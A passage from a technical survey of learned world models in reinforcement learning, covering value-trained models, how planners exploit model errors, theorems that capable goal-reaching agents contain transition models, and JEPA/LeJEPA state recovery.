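The first term is the error that matters, the second is the variance of the model's samples, and the 9 is the variance of the real outcome. The true model, with $p=0.9$, has a loss of 18. A model in which the grasp never fails has a loss of 10, so training favors it. Voelcker and colleagues correct this by drawing several samples from the model, estimating their variance and subtracting it. MuZero avoids the problem because its dynamics are deterministic. Voelcker and colleagues prove that a deterministic model can match one-step expected values even in a stochastic world, but in their experiments stochastic models still performed better in some environments.

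The strongest reason to want an accurate model anyway is that people may use it for something else. If the robot's owner asks it to switch off the television, a model trained on cup-carrying values may hold no information about the screen. Even if the new task involves the same objects, rewards in new places create new value functions, and errors that used to cancel may no longer do so. The training loss can't be used to detect these errors, because it was zero for them. A person who used the maze model to check a route would see diagonal moves that the real agent can't make. A planner can reuse an accurate kernel with any new reward.

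Training a model for value is also difficult in practice because the agent learns the values at the same time as the model. A feature that seems irrelevant to its early, poor value estimates may never enter the latent, so later estimates can't use it. *Value Gradient weighted Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that value-aware losses had brought little practical gain despite the theory behind them. It returns to predicting the state, but weights the errors by how steeply the estimated value changes. *λ-models* (2023) notes that value-based losses alone can be too weak for stable learning, and adds a stabilising loss. TD-MPC2 also predicts latents along with rewards and values.

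### Smoothness can matter more than accuracy

Some methods improve a policy by calculating how a small change in its actions would change the predicted reward, then adjusting the actions in the direction that raises it. These methods depend on the slope of the model's predictions, which can be useless even when the model is accurate. *PWM* (Georgiev, Giridhar and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a ball thrown at a fixed speed towards a wall, where the aim is to choose the angle that sends it farthest. A ball that hits the wall sticks to it, but one thrown slightly higher may clear it, so a small change in angle can make the distance jump.

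They compared the true physics with two networks, starting each search from the same angle. One network had stronger regularisation, a constraint that makes a network's outputs vary more gently.

| Model | Model error | Shortfall from the best throw |
|---|---|---|
| True physics | 0 | 16.85 |
| Network with little regularisation | 0.71 | 16.05 |
| Network with more regularisation | 1.13 | 3.47 |

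The true model did worst because the search followed the local slope to a poor solution and stopped. A planner that tried angles across the whole range would have found the best throw with the true model. So the result applies to this kind of optimiser, and a different one could reverse the ranking of the models.

The effect also appeared in larger tasks. On five simulated locomotion tasks taken together, Georgiev and colleagues earned more reward with a learned model than a similar method did by calculating slopes through the true simulator. When they made contact with the ground stiffer and more realistic in one task, the simulator-based method lost 48 per cent of its reward, while the reward from their method barely changed. In a simulated four-legged robot, world models with more regularisation had higher prediction loss but eventually produced better policies. Part of that loss measures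 error in each network's own latents, whose scale may differ between networks, so the ball experiment is the cleaner comparison.

Training the same world model for longer improved the policies it produced, so the model should still be trained well. Once a network is reasonably accurate, though, giving up detail at sharp jumps can help if the resulting gradients are more useful for improving the policy.

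### A model trained on value alone

MuZero-style training needs rewards, which many datasets lack. Hu and Xu (2026), in *VPFlow*, avoid this by treating any state that an agent reached later in a recording as if it had been the goal. If the goal came $d$ steps later and each step before it costs 1, the value is

$$-\frac{1-\gamma^d}{1-\gamma}.$$

The encoder, the dynamics and the value network are trained together, so that the value predicted from each simulated latent matches the number of steps the recorded agent took to reach the goal. No part of the loss compares the latent with the encoding of the real future. Since the goal varies, the latent has to support many value functions, which restricts the model more than a single reward would. The targets still depend on the behaviour policy, because they count the steps the agent took even if a shorter route existed.

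On 17 datasets with direct access to the state, VPFlow reached the goal 63.2 per cent of the time, against 32.9 per cent for the best compared method without a world model. On 13 image datasets, the figures were 37.6 and 27.5 per cent. Three planners whose latents are trained to predict future latents, including LeWorldModel and TD-MPC2, scored zero on 12 of the 13 image datasets.

Hu and Xu also replaced value prediction with latent prediction in their own system. The error in predicting the next latent fell by one to eight orders of magnitude, yet success dropped from 78.4 to 28.0 per cent on one dataset and from 79.2 per cent to zero on another. They conclude that planning doesn't need accurate state prediction, but this comparison supports a narrower claim because the replacement had no guard against collapse. On the dataset where success fell to zero, the latents had collapsed, so the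 low error wasn't evidence of an accurate model.

The other planners may also have failed because of the way they search. VPFlow has a network that turns random noise into action sequences like those in the data, and it plans by searching over the noise. Across all 30 datasets it succeeded 52.1 per cent of the time, compared with 28.0 per cent when it acted without any search. When Hu and Xu used a standard search over raw actions with the same world model, success fell to 10.0 per cent, which was worse than with no search.

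### How planning finds a model's mistakes

A search can do this much harm because it selects for errors. Suppose 1,000 plans are all truly worth 0, and a model's estimate of each is off by random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The best-looking plan will have a predicted value of about 3.2, all of it error. With ten plans, the figure would be about 1.5, so searching more plans increases the overestimate. In practice, the errors are also largest for actions unlike those in the training data, and the planner's objective does nothing to discourage those actions. People call this *exploiting* the model, although the planner is only doing what its objective rewards.

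In *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, Parthasarathy, Kalra and colleagues (2025) tried two ways to prevent it. They began with DINO-WM, a world model trained on expert trajectories to predict the next latent of a fixed image encoder. Their planner starts with random actions, simulates them, measures how far the final latent is from the goal, and uses the slope of that distance to adjust the actions.

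*Online world modelling* runs the planner's chosen actions in the true simulator, records the states that actually follow, adds them to the training data and continues training the model. The model then learns about the states its planner reaches, including those reached because of an error.

*Adversarial world modelling* needs no simulator. For each training example, it finds small changes to the latent and the action that make the model's prediction worse, then trains the model to predict the original next latent anyway:

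$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb E\Big[\max_{\delta_z,\,\delta_a}\big\|f_\theta(z_t+\delta_z,\ a_t+\delta_a)-z_{t+1}\big\|^2\Big].$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the dynamics network, and limits on $\delta_z$ and $\delta_a$ keep the changes small. They tested both methods on pushing a block into place, steering through a maze and getting past a wall. The table gives success rates in per cent for a gradient-based planner that uses the Adam optimiser.

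| Model | Block, one plan | Block, replanning | Maze, one plan | Maze, replanning | Wall, one plan | Wall, replanning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original DINO-WM | 54 | 76 | 24 | 68 | 10 | 80 |
| Online | 52 | 76 | 14 | 88 | 18 | 80 |
| Adversarial | 82 | 92 | 70 | 94 | 34 | 94 |

Retraining on the planner's own states raised success in the maze from 68 to 88 per cent with replanning but lowered it without replanning, and made little difference elsewhere. The adversarial method helped in every case. With this method and replanning, the slope-following planner equalled or beat a search that samples many action sequences in the original model, and took about a tenth of the time. With a single plan, the search did better in the maze, at 90 per cent against 70. Its published score on the wall task was also higher, at 74 per cent against 34, but Parthasarathy and colleagues got only 32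 when they reran the search.

The block task helps to separate two explanations, greater accuracy where the planner goes and a smoother landscape for it to descend. The original model made larger errors on planned actions than on expert ones, and both methods removed that gap. Yet the online method didn't improve success on this task at all, so greater accuracy where the planner goes was not enough. The adversarial method also smooths the landscape, which fits what Georgiev and colleagues found with the ball. It does this by training on slightly false targets. A slightly stronger push would move the block slightly farther, but the loss trains the model to predict that it wouldn't.

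## When does success at many goals require an accurate model?

Each new goal further limits the errors a value-trained model can make, such as the maze model's error about diagonal moves. If enough goals rule out all errors, then training an agent to reach many goals would indirectly train an accurate model.

Researchers have long disagreed about whether capable agents need models at all. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that intelligent behaviour can arise without one, because the world is its own best model. Roger Conant and Ross Ashby had claimed the opposite in the title of their 1970 paper, *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system*. But *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel et al., 2025) points out that their theorem shows only that, under strong assumptions, a controller that minimises the randomness of its environment acts deterministically.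 A controller that always took the same action would count as a "model" in this sense. More recent theorems start from how well the agent performs.

### Doing well when the world changes

In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove that if an agent has low *regret* under a large enough set of *distributional shifts*, or changes to its environment, an approximate causal model of the environment can be worked out from its policies. Regret is how far the agent's result falls short of the best possible one. A causal model specifies which variables directly affect which others, and with what probabilities. For an optimal agent, the recovered model is exact.

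Suppose an agent earns a reward when a room is bright, and can either flip the lamp switch or open the blinds. Opening the blinds doesn't help at night, and flipping the switch doesn't help if the bulb is dead. If the agent chooses correctly under every combination of these conditions, an observer can infer from its choices that brightness depends on both daylight and the bulb. According to an Alignment Forum post, *summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, the agent must have learned what affects its reward, what affects those causes, and so on through everything upstream of the reward. The model recovered from the agent's choices does not include a television that has no effect on the room's brightness.

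Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, extend the result to agents whose actions affect their environment, such as a robot that moves through a factory and transforms products. The condition is still demanding, because the agent must do well under a large set of distribution shifts and needs a source for the knowledge this requires, usually its training data.

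### Reading a probability from a choice

Richens and colleagues keep the environment fixed and vary the goals. They assume that the environment has finitely many states, at least two actions and unchanging transition probabilities, that the agent sees the full state, and that some sequence of actions leads from any state to any other. A goal is a sequence of steps, such as reaching the kitchen and then switching on the dishwasher, or a choice between several sequences. The number of steps is the goal's *depth*.

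The agent doesn't have to be optimal. For every goal up to depth $n$, its policy $\pi$ must satisfy

$$\Pr(\text{success}\mid\pi)\ \ge\ (1-\delta)\,\max_{\pi'}\Pr(\text{success}\mid\pi'),$$

where $\delta$ is its failure rate relative to the best possible agent.

The earlier example of a robot whose grasp of a cup succeeds with probability 0.9 shows how this reveals a transition probability. An experimenter who doesn't know this number sets the robot a goal that involves ten grasps, with the cup put back after each. The robot reaches the goal if it presses a red button and then at most $k$ grasps succeed, or if it presses a blue button and then more than $k$ succeed. It has to attempt the same grasp ten times either way, so its only decision is which button to press.

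| $k$ | Chance of at most $k$ successes | Chance of more than $k$ | Better button |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.07 | 0.93 | Blue |
| 8 | 0.26 | 0.74 | Blue |
| 9 | 0.65 | 0.35 | Red |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.00 | Red |

As the experimenter raises $k$, an optimal robot switches from blue to red at $k=9$. Dividing 9 by the ten attempts gives an estimate of 0.9 for the grasp's success probability. In general, the switch comes at the median number of successes, which is always close to the average. Ten attempts give only a rough estimate, since a grasp with a success probability of 0.93 would also produce a switch at $k=9$.

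An imperfect robot may change late or early. If $\delta$ is 0.5, the robot may press the worse button whenever that button gives it at least half the best chance of success. At $k=9$, blue gives it a 0.35 chance and red gives it 0.65, and 0.35 is just over half of 0.65. So the change could come at 9 or 10, and the estimate could be 0.9 or 1.

Each attempt adds two steps to the goal and the opening action adds one, so ten attempts require a depth of 21. Richens and colleagues prove that for any depth $n$ above 1, the error in every recovered probability satisfies

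$$\left|\hat P_{ss'}(a)-P_{ss'}(a)\right|\ \le\ \sqrt{\frac{2\,P_{ss'}(a)\,\big(1-P_{ss'}(a)\big)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}},$$

where $P_{ss'}(a)$ is the true probability that action $a$ leads from state $s$ to state $s'$. The bound is largest for a probability of one half:

| Failure rate $\delta$ | Depth 21 | Depth 201 | Depth 2,001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.158 | 0.050 | 0.016 |
| 0.1 | 0.167 | 0.053 | 0.017 |
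| 0.5 | 0.224 | 0.071 | 0.022 |
| 0.9 | 0.500 | 0.158 | 0.050 |

At depth 2,001, an agent that succeeds a tenth as often as the best possible one has the same error bound as an optimal agent at depth 201. For small $\delta$ and large $n$, the error shrinks faster than this bound, roughly as $\delta/\sqrt n + 1/n$.

The bound is weak for rare events. If a bulb blows once in a thousand uses, the bound for an optimal agent at depth 201 is about 0.003, three times the probability of the bulb blowing. The agent could do well at all these goals without having learned that bulbs can blow.

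### Agents with only immediate goals

Deeper goals let the experimenter compare a probability with a known count. If a goal concerns only the next state, the experimenter can only compare actions with each other. The agent can act optimally by always picking the action most likely to reach the target state, whether that likelihood is 0.9 or 0.1.

Richens and colleagues prove that the policy of an optimal agent with only immediate goals places no limit on any transition probability. Any choices the agent makes would also be optimal in a world where every action has the same effect, because all choices are equally good there. In such a world, the probability of any particular next state could be anything from 0 to 1. The agent may still contain a model, but it doesn't need one to succeed.

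### What the policy theorem assumes

The theorem covers any training method and architecture, and it relies only on the agent's choices. This is an advantage over probes, which require access to a network's internal activity and can leave it unclear whether the network or the probe computed the result. But the goals in the proof are close to direct questions about probabilities. The right choice between "at most nine" and "more than nine" depends on how often the grasp works, so an agent that chooses well for every $k$ has in effect reported that probability. Ordinary tasks rarely require such a precise estimate.

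Richens and colleagues tested a simpler version of the procedure in a random world with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random behaviour. The average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.171 for the least experienced agents to 0.066 for the most experienced with goals of depth 10, and from 0.155 to 0.031 with goals of depth 600. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guarantees nothing about the recovered models, but those recovered from the experienced agents were still fairly accurate.

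These agents planned with explicit models they had learned from the random data. The experiment therefore tests whether the procedure can extract a model, but not whether an agent trained without a model acquires one. For the least experienced agents, greater depth barely reduced the error, probably because the procedure was accurately recovering an inaccurate model. Consistent with this, Richens and colleagues show that the same procedure recovers an agent's own model if the agent is competent by the standards of that model instead of the real environment.

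Even a perfect transition kernel may leave out causal structure. Suppose a lamp and a light meter always change in the same time step. The kernel gives the probability of each combination of lamp state and meter reading, but almost any such probabilities are consistent with either the lamp driving the meter or the meter driving the lamp. An agent can plan for every goal without knowing which drives the other, but it needs to know this to predict how the lamp will behave if someone tampers with the meter. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than reaching new goals in the same one.

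### Solving for the next state

The procedure also needs many goals. In *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026) give the number as the depth times the square of the number of states times the number of actions, which is 42,000 for 20 states, 5 actions and depth 21. Their own method needs far fewer because it uses more information about the agent, namely its Q-values.

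A *Q-value*, $Q(s,a,g)$, is the total reward for goal $g$ that an agent expects if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows its policy, with later rewards discounted by $\gamma$. Many agents learn Q-values directly from experience without learning to predict the next state, which is why people call them *model-free*. A Q-value is an average over the states that might come next:

$$Q(s,a,g)=\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,M(s',g),\qquad M(s',g)=r(s',g)+\gamma V(s',g).$$

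Here $r(s',g)$ is the reward for arriving in $s'$, and $V(s',g)$ is the value of continuing from there, computed from the Q-values and the policy. So $M(s',g)$ is the total value of arriving in $s'$ for goal $g$. Reinforcement learning normally uses experience of the transitions to find the Q-values. Letcher and colleagues take the Q-values, the policy and the rewards as given, so only the transition probabilities are unknown.

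Each goal supplies one linear equation in those probabilities. Putting the equations for all goals together gives

$$M\,P(s,a)=Q(s,a),$$

where the matrix $M$ has a row for each goal and a column for each state.

Suppose an action leads to one of three next states with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Under one goal, arriving in these states is worth 1, 1 and 0. The Q-value is then $0.5+0.3=0.8$, which shows that the third state has probability 0.2 but not how the other 0.8 is divided between the first two. Under a second goal, the states are worth 1, 0 and 0, and the Q-value is 0.5. Since probabilities sum to one, there are now three equations:

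$$\begin{pmatrix}1&1&0\\1&0&0\\1&1&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}p_1\\p_2\\p_3\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.8\\0.5\\1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The only solution is 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Two models that were value-equivalent under the first goal now give different values.

If the Q-values are inexact, the second goal has to differ enough from the first. If it had made the states worth 1, 0.99 and 0, exact Q-values would still determine $p_2$, but the difference between the two Q-values would be only a hundredth of $p_2$. An error of 0.005 in one of them would change the estimate of $p_2$ by 0.5. Similarly, in Letcher and colleagues' general bound, the error in the model is at most proportional to the error in the Q-values, but the factor can be very large if the goals are nearly redundant.

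For larger problems they introduce *P-learning*, which starts from a candidate model and adjusts it step by step until its predictions fit the agent's Q-values. When the goals don't fully determine the model, the result depends on the candidate it started from. In the three-state example with only the first goal, starting from equal probabilities would give 0.4 for each of the first two states. P-learning always returns a model, so getting one isn't evidence that the agent's Q-values determine it.

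### How many goals are enough

The number of goals needed depends on how uncertain the next state is. Letcher and colleagues prove that, with exact Q-values, the following numbers of goals are enough for almost every choice of reward functions.

| Finite environment | Sufficient number of goals |
|---|---|
| Deterministic | 1 |
| At most $N$ possible next states for each action, with the possibilities known | $N-1$ |
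| At most $N$ possible next states, with the possibilities unknown | $2N-1$ |
| Any of $S$ states may follow | $S-1$ |

In a deterministic environment, the Q-value of an action equals the value of the one state it leads to. If every state has a different value, the Q-value identifies the next state. When the possible next states are unknown, more goals are needed because two models may each use a different set of $N$ states, so the equations must distinguish up to $2N$ states.

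"Almost every" excludes some very common rewards. In a maze with a reward of 1 at the exit and 0 elsewhere, all squares at the same distance from the exit are worth the same to an optimal agent, so a single such goal can't distinguish them. Letcher and colleagues avoid these ties by adding random noise to the rewards.

Varying the discount factor or the policy can't replace varying the goals. Suppose an action leads to one of three dead ends, where the agent stays forever and receives 0, 1 or 2 at every step. Probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 give an average reward of 1 per step, and so do 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. The action therefore has the same Q-value in both cases, whatever the discount factor or policy. Letcher and colleagues use a world of this kind to prove that, with only one reward function, even the Q-values for every policy and every discount factor can leave the kernel undetermined.

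An experiment tested the finite case in FourRooms, a grid of 68 open cells divided into four rooms. The researchers trained model-free agents on different numbers of goals, extracted a model from each agent's Q-values, and used the model to plan for two goals the agent had never trained on.

| Version of FourRooms | Training goals | Reward from planning in the extracted model |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic, with noise added to rewards | 1 | Optimal |
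| Windy: half of all moves turn 90 degrees left or right | 4 | Within about 1% of optimal |
| Teleporting: four cells send the agent to a random cell in the opposite room | 20 | Within about 0.1% of optimal |

In the windy version, the extraction method was restricted to the current cell and its four neighbours. Five possible next states require four goals in theory, and four were also required in the experiment. Without the restriction, a method would also have to learn which cells are possible next states.

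The teleporting result looks better than the theory's guarantee, which requires nearly as many goals as cells. But all moves outside the four teleporting cells are deterministic, so most of this environment is easy to recover. In one of the two test goals, entering a teleporting cell also ended the episode with no reward, so a planner that avoided those cells could earn high reward without predicting where they led.

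### Four goals for a robot arm

Continuous environments have infinitely many states. Goals in them usually reward the agent for being within a fixed distance of a target, and for such goals Letcher and colleagues' guarantees require targets that cover the whole state space. They nevertheless obtained good results in Reacher, a simulated arm with two joints, using four goals that were all positions for the fingertip. The agent's Q-values were inaccurate, with a normalised squared error of 0.57, but the extracted model's error was only 0.00012.

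A likely reason is that P-learning can work with incorrect values as long as they are consistent with one another. Q-learning trains each state's value to match the reward and value of the next state. P-learning uses these relations between successive states, which can hold even when the values are wrong overall. The extracted model's design may also contribute to the very low error. The model adds a predicted change to the current state and starts out predicting almost no change, which is already fairly accurate because an arm moves little in one short time step.

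In a harder test, Letcher and colleagues used the extracted model to plan policies for three new goals: a fingertip position twice as far out as any in training, a specific pair of joint angles, and a specific pair of joint speeds. All three policies were close to optimal, although no training goal had involved speed. Goals about position may have been enough because an agent has to take joint speeds into account to predict where a fingertip will be.

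Letcher and colleagues found something similar in MountainCar, where a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. They trained one agent on four positions and another on four speeds, and the two extracted models were 42 times closer to each other than to the true dynamics. They take this as evidence that agents with very different goals can contain similar models. It also means the models shared most of their errors. Both came from the same kind of network and the same extraction procedure, so the method, rather than the agents, may account for some of the similarity.

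Letcher and colleagues trained Reacher agents with 42 network sizes, ten times each. Sizes that earned more reward on the four training goals also had more accurate extracted models, with a rank correlation of 0.98. The correlation between training reward and the reward from planning for new goals was 0.95. Both correlations are far stronger than those Lambert and colleagues measured between likelihood and reward. But the agents differed only in network size, not in goals, environment or training method. A larger network could improve both the values and the model extracted from them, so these results don't show that a high score in general indicates an accurate model.

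### What an extracted model is evidence of

These theorems establish that an agent's behaviour or values contain enough information to work out the transition kernel, but not that the agent stores the kernel in a separate part or plans with it. A table listing the best action for every history and goal would satisfy the assumptions of Richens and colleagues. Their procedure would recover an accurate model from it, even though the table contains no transition probabilities.

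An agent's values may be enough to work out how its environment behaves, even if the agent can't use that information for a new task. Similarly, a large number determines its prime factors, but someone who has the number may be unable to find them. In Reacher, Letcher and colleagues got near-optimal behaviour on new goals by extracting a model and running a planner in it. They didn't show that the original agent could reach those goals unaided.

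Richens and colleagues infer that there is "no model-free path to general agents", and that this removes a main reason for avoiding explicit models. The first claim is true in the sense that a sufficiently general agent must have acquired the information in a model, but this doesn't imply that engineers have to train a model explicitly. Letcher and colleagues' agents acquired much of that information through model-free training. Separately, an explicit model may still be easier to inspect and reuse.

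The assumption of competence is also hard to check. A single benchmark score is an average over its tasks, so an agent could score 80 per cent by mastering four-fifths of them and failing the rest completely. The experiment by Richens and colleagues suggests that some complete failures are tolerable, but their goals covered every transition in the environment. Even thousands of tasks would provide no information about a particular action if none of them depended on what it does. $\delta$ also compares an agent with the best possible one, and nobody can usually calculate that agent's success rate without already knowing the transition kernel.

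Within their conditions, though, success at a rich set of goals requires an accurate model, while success at a single reward often does not. If an agent sees the full state and is optimal for every goal, greater goal depth determines the kernel to any desired precision, including the effects of actions that a routine operator would never have tried. This is interventional accuracy, obtained from a training signal that contains only success and failure. Richens and colleagues leave open what an agent would have to learn about hidden variables if it saw only part of the state, as a robot with a camera does.

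## Can prediction in a learned representation recover the true state?

A robot with a camera doesn't see the full state and may have no rewards to learn from. A JEPA learns by predicting latents and needs neither the full state nor rewards. Under the strict conditions described earlier, every optimum of LeJEPA recovers the state up to a rotation or reflection. The proof shows why those conditions matter and where real systems depart from them.

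### How to stop a latent from collapsing

A JEPA for robots has an encoder $f$ and a predictor $g$. Given an observation $x$, an action $a$ and the next observation $x'$, training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|g(f(x),a)-f(x')\|^2.$$

Because the encoder also produces the target, this loss allows collapse. If the data are films of many rooms, an encoder could reach zero loss by recording only the colour of the walls, which doesn't change within a film. *LeJEPA* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2025) distinguishes complete collapse from dimensional collapse, where the latents still vary but in only a few directions.

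Engineers have tried several safeguards. Contrastive methods push the latents of unrelated images apart. VICReg penalises latent coordinates that vary too little or correlate with one another. Teacher-student methods take the target from a slowly updated copy of the encoder, which the loss doesn't adjust directly. DINO-WM avoids the problem by using a frozen image encoder.

Balestriero and LeCun argue that the safeguards used while an encoder is still being trained each have at least two of four faults: degenerate latents can satisfy the criterion, computation grows with the square of the batch or latent size, the method is sensitive to data and settings, and nobody knows what it guarantees. As *LeWorldModel* points out, teacher-student training also doesn't in general minimise any well-defined objective, so anyone who wants a guarantee has no set of optima to examine.

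LeJEPA instead requires the latents to follow a standard bell curve in every direction, a distribution called an isotropic Gaussian. Balestriero and LeCun chose it because someone may later want to train a probe on the finished latents for any task. If the latents vary much more in some directions than in others, a probe will do poorly on tasks that depend on the directions with little variation. Balestriero and LeCun prove that equal spread is best for linear probes, and that the isotropic Gaussian is the unique best distribution for two kinds of nonlinear probe. The true state of the world is not part of their argument.

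It is hard to test whether a cloud of points in hundreds of dimensions has this shape. Balestriero and LeCun's penalty, *SIGReg*, picks many random directions, projects the latents onto each one, and measures how far the distribution of the resulting numbers is from a bell curve. By the Cramér–Wold theorem, if the projections match those of the target distribution in every direction, the whole distribution matches too. The full loss is the prediction error plus SIGReg times a weight, and that weight is the only setting that needs much tuning.

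### Why Gaussian latents aren't enough

A latent can have exactly the right distribution and still scramble the state. If two independent bell-curve variables have the same spread, plotting each pair of values as a point gives a round cloud. Rotating each point about the centre by an angle that grows with its distance from the centre swirls the points but leaves their distribution unchanged, because the cloud is round and every point keeps its distance. An encoder that outputs the swirled coordinates would satisfy SIGReg perfectly.

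The swirl is an instance of a negative result from 1999. Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed that when an unknown nonlinear process has mixed independent variables, nobody can in general recover them from the mixed observations alone. Recovery requires a further assumption, and later work has used changes over time, known side information or limits on the mixing process.

LeJEPA gets its extra information from pairs of successive states. The two states are usually close together, but if their distances from the centre differ slightly, the swirl turns them by different angles and moves them apart. The prediction term penalises this, but SIGReg doesn't.

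### Why every distortion raises the loss

In the world that Klindt and colleagues assume, each hidden variable follows

$$z' = \rho z + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\eta,$$

where $\eta$ is fresh bell-curve noise. The square root keeps the variance at 1, so the distribution doesn't change over time. If each of the $N$ latent coordinates $h_i$ has mean 0 and variance 1, the LeJEPA loss, which has no predictor, expands to

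$$\mathbb{E}\|h(z')-h(z)\|^2 = 2N - 2\sum_{i=1}^N \mathbb{E}[h_i(z')\,h_i(z)].$$

Minimising the distance is therefore the same as maximising the correlation between the two views. The hidden variable itself has correlation $\rho$. For its square, averaging over the noise gives

$$\mathbb{E}[z'^2-1 \mid z] = \rho^2 z^2 + (1-\rho^2) - 1 = \rho^2(z^2-1),$$

so the correlation is only $\rho^2$. The same pattern holds for the Hermite polynomials, a standard set of building blocks for functions of bell-curve variables. A building block of degree $d$ keeps correlation $\rho^d$. If $\rho$ is 0.9, a linear function keeps 0.9, a quadratic one 0.81 and a cubic one 0.73. The product of two different hidden variables has degree 2, so it also keeps 0.81.

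Any latent coordinate is a sum of such pieces. If a share $w_d$ of its variance comes from degree $d$, its correlation is

$$w_1\rho + w_2\rho^2 + w_3\rho^3 + \cdots \le \rho,$$

with equality only if it is entirely linear. A coordinate that is 90 per cent linear and 10 per cent quadratic has a correlation of 0.891, which raises its share of the loss from 0.2 to 0.218. So at the optimum every coordinate is a weighted sum of the hidden variables. Since the coordinates must also be uncorrelated and have equal variance, the weights form a rotation or reflection. The latents then follow the same rule as the hidden variables, with the same $\rho$ and the same amount of noise.

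Klindt and colleagues checked their proofs by computer, taking some standard background results as given. The proof applies to any encoder and uses only the latents' variances and correlations. VICReg controls just these, so it should work as well as SIGReg in the world the proof assumes. *The SIGReg Objective as Variational Free Energy* (2026) therefore concludes that recovering the state is no reason to prefer SIGReg.

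Real training stops short of the optimum. Let $\delta$ be the excess loss above the minimum and $\varepsilon$ the distance of the latents' covariance from the ideal one. Then for some rotation or reflection $Q$,

$$\mathbb{E}\|h(z)-Qz\|^2 \le D + (\varepsilon+D)^2, \qquad D=\frac{\delta}{2\rho(1-\rho)}.$$

For a single hidden variable and the coordinate that is 10 per cent quadratic, $\delta$ is 0.018 and $D$ is 0.1. The bound is 0.11, and the actual error is 0.103. If the two views were closer together, with $\rho=0.99$, the same excess loss would give $D=0.91$. When successive frames are almost identical, even a badly distorted latent has nearly the minimum loss.

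### Which worlds allow it

Klindt and colleagues also prove a converse. Among worlds whose hidden variables are independent, keep the same distribution over time, and change by a drift plus independent noise, only those with Gaussian variables guarantee linear recovery. In the others, the function of a hidden variable that stays most correlated over time is nonlinear, though it always rises or always falls. An encoder that learned this function would preserve the order of the variable's values but stretch some parts of the range more than others.

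The converse depends on the hidden variables being ordinary numbers on a line, but many real quantities aren't. A joint angle returns to its starting value after a full turn, and a viewing direction is a point on a sphere. *Beyond Gaussian Worlds* (Nicollier, Meinhardt-Llopis and colleagues, 2026) proves that if the state is spread evenly over a sphere, and a penalty requires the same of the latents, every optimum again recovers the state up to a rotation or reflection. In the paper's experiments, a penalty that matched the shape of the state space gave better recovery when training succeeded, while a mismatched one distorted the state. An engineer therefore has to know something about that shape in advance to choose the right penalty.

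When the assumptions hold, recovery works at large scale. Klindt and colleagues scrambled up to 4,096 hidden variables with an unknown nonlinear function and trained encoders to recover them. SIGReg and VICReg both reached an $R^2$ above 0.999 at every size up to 2,048. At 4,096, SIGReg's $R^2$ fell to 0.66 with 256 examples per training step but returned to 0.999 with 1,024. A contrastive loss did much worse at most of the larger sizes. In a smaller test with eight hidden variables, an encoder with too few coordinates recovered some variables well and dropped the rest, instead of partially recovering all of them.

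Their most instructive test included data that broke the theorem's assumptions. They rendered images of Reacher, the simulated arm with two joints, and trained encoders on two kinds of image pairs. In one kind, the joint angles followed the bell-curve model that the theorem assumes. The other kind came from recordings of agents that had learned to move the arm to a target.

The true angles explained about 95 per cent of the latent's variation with the theorem's pairs when $\rho$ was 0.9 or more, but never more than half with the recordings. When the frames in each pair were one step apart, a linear probe could partly recover the first joint's angle ($R^2=0.71$) but not the second's. When they were eight steps apart, it could recover both with an $R^2$ of about 0.8.

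The arm and the images were the same in both cases, so the difference came from how the arm had moved. The recordings broke several assumptions at once, so the experiment doesn't show which mattered most. Klindt and colleagues recommend collecting data with something close to a random walk, because a competent agent visits only a narrow range of states.

The better encoder was also better for planning. Because a rotation preserves distances, a straight line between two latents corresponds to a straight line between two arm positions. Klindt and colleagues drew straight lines between the latents for 30 pairs of positions. The paths from the encoder trained on bell-curve data were statistically indistinguishable from the shortest paths, while those from the other encoder were longer.

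### Slow features displace fast ones

The theorem assumes that every hidden variable has the same $\rho$, but in most scenes some things change faster than others. Suppose a latent has two coordinates, and the world has a slow variable with $\rho=0.99$ and a fast one with $\rho=0.9$. If the penalty controls only variances and correlations, the best pair of coordinates is the slow variable and its own square, because the square has a correlation of 0.98, higher than the fast variable's 0.9. The latent leaves out the fast variable even though it has room for both. SIGReg would rule out this solution, since the latents would lie on a curve instead of filling a round cloud, but the theorem doesn't cover which solution would replace it.

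*Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features* (2022) reports this failure in a video of three dots. JEPAs trained with VICReg or a contrastive loss represented only the dot that stayed still and missed the dot that the actions moved, which would be the most useful for control. A model trained by reconstruction captured both of these dots, and one trained to predict actions captured the dot that the actions moved.

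Whether a latent keeps a feature depends on more than the feature's own speed and predictability, because features can help to predict one another. *Predictive Closure* (Levy, 2026) gives the example of a traffic light. Its changes may be unpredictable, but its colour helps to predict whether the traffic will stop. If the latent includes the traffic, including the light as well can improve its predictions. In controlled experiments, Levy found that networks could represent an unpredictable feature better when it helped to predict others. The flickering patch in Pendharkar's experiment didn't help to predict the rest of the image, and latent prediction dropped it.

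### Separating the variables

Even perfect LeJEPA training leaves the hidden variables mixed. *DSReg* (Zheng, Klindt and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that must slide a cup to the left without touching a knife. If one latent coordinate combines the cup's position with the knife's, a controller that changes this coordinate to move the cup will also plan to move the knife. This mixing doesn't affect a planner that uses only distances between whole latents, but it is a problem for anyone who wants to inspect or control one variable at a time.

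Statistics of the latents alone can't identify the correct rotation, because the latents' distribution is the same after any rotation. But rotating the latents does change how the observations depend on each one. Suppose a cup's position affects pixels 1 and 2, and the room's lighting affects pixels 1, 2 and 3, for a total of five effects. If the latents are instead two mixtures of position and lighting, each mixture generally affects all three pixels, for a total of six. Zheng and colleagues therefore look for the rotation with the fewest effects.

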